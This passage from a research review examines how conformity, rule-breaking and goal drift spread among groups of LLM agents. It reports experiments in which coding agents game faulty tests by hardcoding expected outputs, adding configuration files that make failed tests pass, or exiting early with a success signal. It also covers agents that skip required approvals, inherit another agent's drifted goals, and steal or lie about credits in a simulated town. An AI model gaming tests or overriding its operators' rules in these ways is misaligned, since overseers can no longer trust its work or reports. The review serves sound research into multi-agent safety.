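The share of opinion pairs in the region where a group can get stuck was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, which the study calls ChatGPT. To check the region's boundary, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavored side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they went back.

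On many pairs, this does not happen. Gemma groups that started with a large majority for fossil fuels always returned to renewable energy, because the model's bias toward renewables was too strong. Llama 3.1 8B groups did not get stuck on the gender pair either. Smaller models like this one generally followed majorities less closely.

The shares apply to this particular list of opinions and this prompt. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five wordings tested, but a change of wording could move a pair across the boundary. Group size mattered less. Between 20 and 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups may get stuck somewhat more easily on an opinion their members would not hold alone.

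The researchers estimated each model's bias from choices it made while shown the list of peers, and never asked an agent for its opinion without that list. Their results therefore show that a group can hold an opinion its members would usually reject if the group were evenly split, which is slightly different from rejecting it when asked alone.

### Conventions that nobody planted

Experiments with a naming game measure what an agent chooses before it has interacted with other agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly drew random pairs of agents from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if their letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five encounters but was not told in its prompt that it belonged to a group.

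The whole group still settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, each with as many pairings as there were agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one. Nobody planted a letter, so the experiment meets the condition that agents are exposed only to ordinary peers. But agents earned points for matching, so they had a good reason to agree, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road.

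Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents showed no preference in their first choice. With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 70B picked M 51% of the time in its first encounter, 49% in its second and 56% in its third.

The preference was in how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had met the opposite letter both times, picked M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it picked Q next only 45% of the time. Testing first choices could not have revealed this asymmetry, because it appears only after certain experiences.

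Some conventions were also easier to overturn than others. After a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group before the rest switched, depending on the model and the letter. One model's groups abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the same game with pairs of socially loaded words. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate thousands of games. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse the agents' initial preference, or create one where there had been none. For example, Llama 3.1 70B initially preferred "straight" to "gay," but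 groups of six or more came to favor "gay."

This is the clearest case of a group settling on something its members would not choose alone. However, the agents were earning points by matching words, so the result is not about their views on sexuality.

Larger groups were also more predictable. As Flint and colleagues increased the size of GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African," the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100%. A pilot with a few agents could therefore give mixed results even though a large deployment would settle on the same option every time.

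### How large a group can agree

Agents can also reach agreement without memory, points, or a reason to prefer one option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) showed agents a list of their peers' choices between two neutral options. Most of the ten models followed the same curve as in the later study, but with no bias (h = 0).

Without a bias, a group can settle on either side. It begins to lean one way when the pull, β, exceeds 1, but full agreement requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

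For most models, the pull weakened as the group grew, which put a practical limit on group size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old, and GPT-4 Turbo's coordination time at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. The newer models in the study of opinion pairs did not show this weakening up to 500 agents, so the limit may not apply to them.

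This kind of agreement requires very little. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The outcome was also arbitrary, which matters more for the study of drift. Two identical groups in the same company could settle on opposite practices, and neither practice would be evidence of what the agents prefer.

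### When agents exchange reasons

An agent that sees only a list of names and opinions can judge an opinion's support only by how many others hold it. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, had agents write to one another instead. They simulated over 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents running on one of four small models. Each agent had its own persona or area of mathematical expertise, and had friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. In each of eight rounds, it read its neighbors' latest messages, gave an answer and wrote two sentences supporting it. It did not keep messages from earlier rounds.

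Discussion helped on competition mathematics problems with two possible answers. With all four models, groups with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than groups with a right majority switched to the wrong one. The researchers fitted a version of the majority-and-bias rule with separate strengths for different kinds of neighbor. In the fitted rule, friendly neighbors with the right answer had more influence than friendly neighbors with the wrong one.

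Their rule does not account for the content of the messages, so it cannot explain why correct neighbors had more influence. One possible reason is that the prompt forbade agents to work through a problem before answering but told them to give a reason in their messages. Some of the gain may come from agents reading in their neighbors' messages a little of the reasoning they had not been allowed to do themselves.

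Three of the four models moved to the right on political statements. The figures below come from 12 statements, six that a left-leaning agent would endorse and six that a right-leaning agent would.

| Model | Groups leaning right before any messages | After eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
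| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | Slightly under 53% | 13% | 15% |

GPT-4o-mini is the most informative case because most of its groups started on the left, but the groups still moved to the right. They were not simply exaggerating their initial majority, so a survey of the agents before they talked would not have predicted which way they would move.

These percentages probably overstate how much ordinary discussion changes agents' answers. The researchers kept only the questions on which a model's answers varied most between attempts, because opinions on the others would hardly have changed. Some of the change also had nothing to do with content. On the mathematics problems, the share of Llama's answers with one of the two labels fell from 39% to 16%, although each label was correct equally often.

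When El and colleagues ran the same group four times with the same question and connections, the runs often ended differently, which made individual groups hard to predict. The fitted rule predicted the overall mix of outcomes better than any one group's outcome. It also worked for a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It predicted their opinions in the next round with about 80% accuracy, on a measure where copying the current opinions scores 50%. So the pattern is not confined to small, older models, although this test did not measure whether the group's politics drifted.

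### From two opinions to a working office

The most obvious difference between these simulated groups and the purchasing agent and its peers is that the agent has more than two options. It can order part of the shipment, ask a manager or wait. A middle course may keep a group from splitting into two camps. It could also let the group drift in small steps, which simulations with only two labels cannot show.

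Peer pressure can still change an agent's answer when the agent sees only part of the group. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents their own previous answer and the percentage of their immediate neighbors who disagreed. The response was again S-shaped. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its neighbors disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change when only a minority did. The response also depended on whether the agent was moving from yes to no or from no to yes, so the wording of a question can bias the result.

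A partial view can be worse than a full one if it is lopsided, because an agent responds to the majority it sees, which may not be the real one. Suppose 40 of the company's 50 agents always get approval and never mention it, while the other ten leave a note in the shared folder whenever an urgent order goes out before approval. An agent reading the folder would see only the exceptions.

A third difference is that the simulated agents had no instructions favoring either side. The approval rule in the purchasing agent's system prompt should act as a strong bias, and in this model a strong enough bias makes the trap impossible. The boundary h_c is always below 1, and an agent with h = 1 is undecided when every peer disagrees with it. An operator could therefore test the agent by showing it a folder in which every peer skips approval. If it still asks for approval more than half the time, its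 h is above 1, and the model predicts that a group of such agents cannot get stuck skipping approval. None of these studies measured the bias that a written rule creates.

The most important difference is that De Marzo and colleagues set the starting majority themselves. In a group of 50 agents like those in the worked example, at least 36 must start with the less favored opinion for the group to get stuck on it. If each agent started by picking the favored opinion 69% of the time, the chance of this would be less than one in ten million.

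Groups left to themselves are more likely to exaggerate a bias their members already share. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found this in a more realistic task, in which ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios and revised them after seeing one another's. The agents chose their own starting portfolios, which already favored American companies. At a low sampling temperature (the randomness in the models' choice of words), the group settled within one or two rounds on a portfolio weighted heavily toward American companies, and its returns were worse than at higher temperatures.

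More randomness weakened the effect, as did giving the agents different temperatures. In simpler tasks, Okawa also weakened it by letting each agent see fewer peers or by mixing models from different companies. Mixing models may help less when they share the same biases, and in the study of opinion pairs, most models' biases were broadly similar.

Still, an ordinary event could give a group an unusual starting majority without anyone planting it. Suppose the company's approval system fails for a week, and management allows orders to go out without approval. All 50 agents send orders this way, and the folder fills with notes about unapproved orders. Management restores the rule once the system works again. If the agents give more weight to one another's notes than to the rule, they could keep skipping approval, each because most of the others do.

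No study here has tested such a case. A test would need two groups with the same written rule, one starting from a week of approved orders and the other from a week of permitted exceptions. A lasting difference in how often they asked for approval would come from the groups' histories, since the agents and their instructions would be identical. If both groups ended up asking equally often, the exceptions would have had no lasting effect.

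## Does rule-breaking or neglect of goals spread from one agent to another?

Experiments in which agents work under a written rule are more like the purchasing agent's situation than the opinion simulations are. Most of these experiments use programming tasks, because software can check whether an agent's code broke the rule.

They study reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. A programming task usually comes with tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with expected answers. Suppose one test wrongly expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by writing one that returns 5 for that input and adds correctly everywhere else.

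Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with tasks like this, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write special code for test inputs. An agent that could not finish honestly was to write ABORT and explain why.

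### Cheating before anyone sets an example

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because one test was faulty, the check accepted code that cheated and rejected correct code.

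In the first round, 33% of the agents (133 of 408) cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no teammate's example to follow. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system labels code "accepted" when it passes the visible tests. Of the single agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence. The instructions caused this early shift, but an operator who saw it appear when agents joined a team might blame the team.

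In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody had planted these cheats, so this is the study's best evidence about ordinary peers. But part of the gap probably comes from the problems themselves, because a problem that led one agent to cheat was probably more likely to lead its teammates to cheat too, even if they had never seen its code.

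Planting the cheats removes this difficulty because the experimenter decides which agents see one. The table shows the share of agents that cheated when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had most of the effect, so an individual agent's behavior jumped instead of drifting. Vaid also planted the cheats in the experiments on labels, other models, new problems and large networks, so those results are only partial evidence about ordinary contact between agents.

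Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had a similar effect on every OpenAI model tested and on two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

### What the labels changed

Vaid showed agents the same cheating code and changed only the record of whether it had been accepted, to separate the effect of the cheat from the effect of its label. Nearly all agents copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted" (96% in one experiment). Fewer copied it when it was labeled "rejected," had no label, or had been accepted but later reversed by an audit. Even so, seeing a rejected cheat still led most agents to cheat.

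In another experiment, a careful AI reviewer did not solve the problem either. It read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, almost all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

The label and the sentence about acceptance had partly overlapping effects. With both present, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 74 without the label and 68 without the sentence. Telling agents that the record was only for information reduced GPT-4.1's rate slightly, from 86% to 80%. A note saying that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%, perhaps because it made the acceptance look like a mistake. The same note had less effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose rate fell from 95% to 81%.

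Vaid also compared activations in Llama 3.1 8B to find the direction that corresponds to being told that cheating on the tests is allowed. On a scale along this direction, 0 is the model working alone and 1 is the model after being told it may cheat. A teammate's accepted cheat moved the model to 0.49, and the same cheat without labels moved it to 0.35.

Most of the movement therefore came from seeing the cheat at all. The label added 0.14, but each of the two estimates is uncertain by about 0.12, so that increase could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B is also much smaller than the models in the main experiments, and those models may represent permission differently.

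### Permission or a method?

An agent that sees a teammate's cheating accepted might take this as permission to cheat, as it might with the notes about unapproved orders. It might also learn how to cheat from the teammate's passing code, just as the purchasing agent might learn from a note that the order form works with the approval field left blank. If permission is the main cause, an operator should make clear that the cheating was not acceptable, but if the agent is mainly copying the method, the operator should remove the example.

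Vaid's results support both explanations. The sentence about acceptance made agents cheat when they had no code to copy, and rejected cheats also spread, so neither a method nor approval is necessary for cheating to spread. When Vaid gave single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and presenting the snippet as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference.

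In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested the effect of a teammate's message when there was no code to copy. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents on the same model and a scripted fourth member. Every agent had a different programming task with one faulty test, so a teammate's solution would have been useless. After each agent had run its tests once, the scripted member said that it had hardcoded the expected answer and that everyone did so, said that it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent.

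| Model | Silent peer | Peer admits cheating | Peer reports honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 98% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 90% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 66.2% | 55.7% |

The average effect of the bad example is small, partly because several models had little room to change. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the cheat into their code before the peer sent its message, and none of them read it. DeepSeek agents usually tried an honest solution first, so there was still time for a peer to influence them. The honest peer influenced them more than the dishonest one did.

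The high rate with a silent peer may have the same cause as the cheating in Vaid's new teams, since these agents were also told that a task is accepted when all tests pass. Their instructions were also looser, because they forbade modifying the test file but did not explicitly forbid writing special code for one input, which the researchers counted as cheating.

Some agents also repeated the peer's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice after the peer admitted to it, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. They often called it the team's norm, although only one member had spoken. This fits the permission explanation, but an agent may write such a justification after deciding to cheat.

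*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) is an even purer test of permission, because breaking its rule took no skill. Twelve models acted as purchasing agents, with instructions that mentioned an environmental regulation covering orders above $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, so a model could break the rule just by choosing a cheaper supplier.

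News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok 4.1 Fast. News that a peer had been fined had a larger effect, raising compliance. When the fine was small and unlikely, this news raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. These agents may have been revising their estimate of the risk in response to evidence rather than conforming to their peers.

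Permission from peers therefore seems to matter in some models, but alone it rarely has as much effect as an accepted, working cheat. Urgency can matter more than either. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests with a small fine and no added instruction to obey the law, compliance with the law was 9% or lower in every model when an employee said an order was urgent. The purchasing agent in the running example skips approval mainly for urgent orders, so a control arm would need just as many urgent orders. Otherwise, the company might blame the peers' notes for skipped approvals that the deadlines caused.

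### From one agent to 256

Small teams cannot show how far cheating spreads, so Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were ordinary. Each agent could see only the unlabeled code that its six neighbors submitted in the previous round.

On one programming problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose every round, from 11% at the start to 30% three rounds later. At the start, only the planted cheater's six neighbors, about 3% of the 191 agents, could have seen a cheat. Most of the agents that cheated at the start must therefore have done so without seeing another agent cheat.

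A follow-up experiment suggests why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Seeing honest work can apparently encourage agents to cheat if that work fails the test.

After that, cheating followed the connections between agents. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The group drifted gradually because each new cheat exposed more agents in the next round, but a single agent could still change abruptly in the round when a neighbor first cheated. Cheating ended up somewhat more common in randomly connected networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%), where an agent's neighbors are also one another's neighbors, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

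On the other problem, the planted cheat did not spread, and none of 3,055 agents cheated. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these agents had not picked up the habit and then dropped it. Cheating spread on one of the two problems, which shows that such spread is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Vaid tested separately whether cheating carries over to new work. Agents solved two problems in one conversation, and the record for the second was always empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record for the first problem was also empty.

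The agents kept the habit after the example was no longer in the record, but the first problem was still in their context. When a fresh agent continued from written notes alone, the difference largely disappeared. The experiment therefore shows that the habit persisted across tasks within a session, but it does not show a lasting change in the model's preferences.

### Why models rank differently

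In the experiments by Vaid and by Ozer and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while OpenAI's models often did. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite ranking with earlier versions of the models.

They first trained small open models by rewarding them for passing flawed tests, until the models learned to trick the software that runs the tests. One model mainly added a configuration file that made failed tests appear to pass. Another mainly ended the program with a success signal before any failure could be recorded. Other agents then received ten submissions from one of these models, all from different tasks, as references for their own code.

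| Agent's model | Copied the configuration trick | Copied the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The studies used different model versions and different cheats. A configuration file looks like a normal part of a test setup, so an agent might reuse it without recognizing the trick. Special code for one test input is harder to mistake for honest work, and Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade it. The large drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 also shows that who developed a model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

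The number of examples mattered more here than in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the configuration trick in 52% of cases after three reference submissions, 74% after five and 85% after ten. Each figure comes from separate runs, not from one agent followed over time.

GPT-5.5's low rate of cheating rose in longer exchanges, which a test that stopped at the first answer would have missed. The model was again given ten references containing the configuration trick, and it adopted a cheat in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the test results.

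Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. Each agent received references from the one before it, so only the first saw the trained cheater's work. To predict whether cheating would grow, suppose that a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats. An agent that sees k submissions has a chance of about kx of seeing a cheat. Let θ be the chance that it then cheats successfully, and u the chance that it passes when it sees no cheat. The next share is then approximately

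x(next) ≈ (kθ/u) · x

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, where k is the number of references, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the share of tasks agents pass without cheating. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is about 0.6 if agents pass 80% of their tasks without cheating, so cheating fades. If they pass only 40%, the ratio is 1.25 and cheating spreads. Hard tasks are therefore riskier even when agents are no more willing to cheat, because fewer honest solutions are available and cheats make up a larger share of the total.

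The experiments broadly matched this. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early exit became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive, although no one had asked the agents to strengthen the case for cheating.

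Cheating also spread through written plans. When the model that favored the configuration trick wrote plans for other agents and could revise them along the way, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 41% of problems and Claude Opus 4.7 on 10%. Neither cheated with an ordinary planner. But a coding agent is supposed to carry out its plan, so this is closer to obeying an instruction than to following a peer. All these results are only partial evidence about ordinary contact between agents, because the researchers trained the first agent to cheat.

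### Inheriting a neglected goal

An agent can also neglect its goal without breaking a specific rule. Arike and colleagues showed this in stock-trading experiments with models from 2024. Their agents had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when they were told simply to maximize profit but faced pressure in messages to favor lower emissions. Telling the agents emphatically in the system prompt that profit was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

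The researchers also swapped histories between models. Continuing from its own history, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks after it was due to return to its main goal, but it sometimes did when continuing from the history of GPT-4o mini, a weaker model. GPT-4o mini did better with Sonnet's history than with its own. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that one agent can inherit another's drift.

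Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, followed up that hint with newer models. They scored an agent's current portfolio directly, without subtracting a baseline run:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

Suppose an agent with $1 million has $400,000 in stocks that fit its goal and $600,000 in stocks that do not. The fraction is −0.2, so the score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. When the agent invests everything, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. Uninvested money counts as half wrong, so an agent that bought nothing would score 0.5. The score can return to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

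Under pressure alone, the newer models kept to their profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then took one of its drifting runs and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, while the system prompt still set profit as the goal.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal. Results varied considerably between repeats, and every repeat started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the ranking might have been different with another starting run.

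Some of this drift is inertia, because the new model took over a portfolio as well as a history. In a related experiment where the goal switched partway through from low emissions to profit, several models put all their new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Their drift scores stayed high even though their new decisions were correct. An explicit instruction to sell unsuitable holdings fixed this kind of problem for GPT-5-mini but made little difference for most other models.

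A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal. Actions already in the context can apparently keep a model pursuing an old goal, whether that model or another one took them.

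How often a model obeyed the system prompt did not predict how well it resisted drift. When the system prompt and a user message gave opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, but it was among the worst at recovering from another agent's history. An agent could therefore pass a short test of obedience and still continue its predecessor's mistakes.

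If the company upgraded its purchasing agent mid-session and kept the old context, the new model would inherit a record of three weeks of skipped approvals. The behavior could spread this way without the old agent persuading the new one. In Vaid's teams, by contrast, agents copied a cheat that they could see was a teammate's work.

Inheritance was weaker in a second setting. Menon and colleagues had agents manage an emergency-room queue with orders to put insured patients first, while the agents received reports of deaths and complaints that put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Each pair in which an uninsured patient was placed ahead of an insured one counted as a mistake, and the score was the share of possible mistakes the agent made. With two insured and two uninsured patients, four mistakes are possible. A queue that alternates, starting with an uninsured patient, contains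 three of them and scores 0.75. A high score can mean that the agent is behaving more humanely than it was instructed to, so drift is not always harmful.

When newer models took over a triage queue from GPT-4o mini under pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, or because of possibly shorter histories or any views the models had about insurance and medical need. The researchers did not separate these explanations, and they ran each triage experiment only five times.

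## What happens in populations of agents that run for days or weeks?

The coding experiments lasted a few rounds, and the experimenters usually controlled what each agent saw. The purchasing agent, by contrast, works beside the same agents for weeks, and nobody chooses the examples it sees. Several studies have come closer to these conditions by letting groups of agents run for days, or hold one conversation after another, mostly without a script. The cause of a change is harder to identify in these studies because the agents share an environment as well as messages.

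### The same models in different company

In *Emergence World*, groups of ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days. They could visit more than 40 places, publish posts, vote on laws and pay one another, and they kept memories, diaries and notes on their relationships. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and an agent whose energy ran out died. They were told that violence and theft were illegal, but they had tools for punching, stealing and arson.

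The researchers built five worlds with the same roles and rules. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. They ran each world several times and found the general outcome consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per world. The table shows the share of actions that broke a rule.

| Model | In a world of its own kind | In the mixed world | Survivors in its own world |
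|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |

The mixed world began with three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents, and three of the ten survived. The researchers suggest that the norms of the surrounding agents made the Grok agents behave better and the Claude agents behave slightly worse.

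The Claude figure represents three violations in 8,168 actions, which is too few to support this. If Claude agents were equally likely to break a rule in either world and took about as many actions in both, the chance that all three violations would fall in the same world is 2 × (½)³ = 0.25.

The researchers give action counts from both worlds for only one Claude agent, Kade, which took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed world. If three violations were scattered at random over those actions, all three would fall in the mixed world about a third of the time.

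Kade committed all three violations on day 10, in a single confrontation with Flora, a Gemini agent that had repeatedly burned Kade's home and the town library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. (The study's list of violations covers punching, theft and arson but not threats, so a strict count would be two.) Because all the violations came from one quarrel, the world in which they occurred is almost no evidence about which world makes Claude agents behave worse.

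The change in Grok's behavior is much too large to attribute to chance. At the rate from their own world, Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions in the mixed world, but they committed ten. However, the two worlds differed in more than the norms of the other agents.

One difference is how often agents were provoked. In the Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched another within hours, and the victim hit back at once. Theft and threats followed in the next 90 minutes, and five agents had broken rules by the end of the first day. A Grok agent with only two other Grok agents around it may have been attacked less often, so it could have broken fewer rules while remaining just as ready to retaliate.

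The roles also differed. Grok played all ten roles in its own world, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommended physical confrontations. In the mixed world, Gemini played that role, and Grok played a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist. The researchers reply that the model matters more than the role, because the agent in Kade's role broke rules in 3.6% of its actions on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. That difference between models doesn't rule out an effect from roles. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both worlds, which should be possible with the researchers' published logs.

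Early deaths could also distort the comparison. All the agents in the Grok world died within four days, so its violation rate covers only a short and desperate period. In the mixed world, Grok agents took about 760 actions each, compared with about 4,080 for each Claude agent, which suggests that the Grok agents died early or did little. Deaths also leave fewer potential victims, because an agent can only punch or rob someone who is nearby and alive. Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then leveled off. The researchers mention growing restraint as a possible reason, but a shrinking population could also explain this.

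It is unclear which norms the agents in the mixed world were exposed to. The paper attributes Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority," but elsewhere it describes the same world as having a "high-violation majority" when it praises the Claude agents for their research. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the world's 237 violations, so most agents rarely broke the rules, but all of them were exposed to frequent violations.

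By a different measure, though, Claude agents behaved better in the mixed world than in the Claude world. The researchers checked suspicious statements against the town's financial records and other logs. They confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude world, more than in any other, mostly by agents that claimed to have no credits while holding some. They confirmed none by a Claude agent in the mixed world. The deceptions in the Claude world came from only a handful of episodes, so chance could explain this difference too.

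### Two worlds are not a before and after

To show drift, researchers have to follow one agent and find that it responds differently to the same situation later on. Even a perfect comparison of two worlds would only show that a model behaves differently in different surroundings.

Kade's record is the closest case in the study, but it doesn't look like gradual drift. Kade broke no rules for nine days, broke three on the tenth, and broke none after that, although Flora's arson got worse. Kade also never burned a building, so it wasn't copying Flora. Retaliation against one attacker is a response to an event, and an agent could have been just as ready to retaliate on its first day.

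To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could have copied Kade's context on days 1, 5 and 15 and given each copy the same provocation. If the later copies had retaliated more often, that would have shown that Kade had drifted. The agents were able to record core beliefs in a file that took priority over the rest of their context. Comparing early and late versions of that file would also show whether their stated values had changed.

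To find out whether a particular peer caused a change, experimenters can replace that peer and keep everything else the same. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) does this with online discussions. The first agent to reply is either neutral or toxic, and the remaining agents are neutral in both versions. A program scores every message for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the effect is

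effect = (others' average toxicity after a toxic reply) − (others' average toxicity after a neutral reply)

The average excludes the first agent's own messages, which would raise the score even if no other agent reacted to them. To apply this design to the simulated town, experimenters would run the mixed world several times with Flora on Gemini and several times with Flora on Claude, then compare the other nine agents. The comparison would measure the effect of everything Flora did to them, including the arson. To isolate the effect of Flora's example, the experimenters would also need runs in which the same buildings burned down by accident.

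### Values missing from the start

A population can end up with the wrong values even if hardly any of its agents drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,238 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values.

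The personas talked in pairs, with about six conversations each, about subjects such as the retirement age and automation in shops. After every conversation, the software stored a summary that included any change of stance and its likely effect on the persona's values. The agent read these summaries in later conversations.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each persona's values from the persona's statements. Under the strict measure, a persona counted as faithful if it clearly leaned toward its assigned values in its first two conversations. It counted as having drifted if its position over its whole history differed from its position in those two conversations.

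| Model | Faithful at the start | Drifted later | Ended with traditional and survival values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2% to 6% drifted later. Few drifted even though the agents had to consider their partner's values at every turn and reflect afterwards on whether to revise their own.

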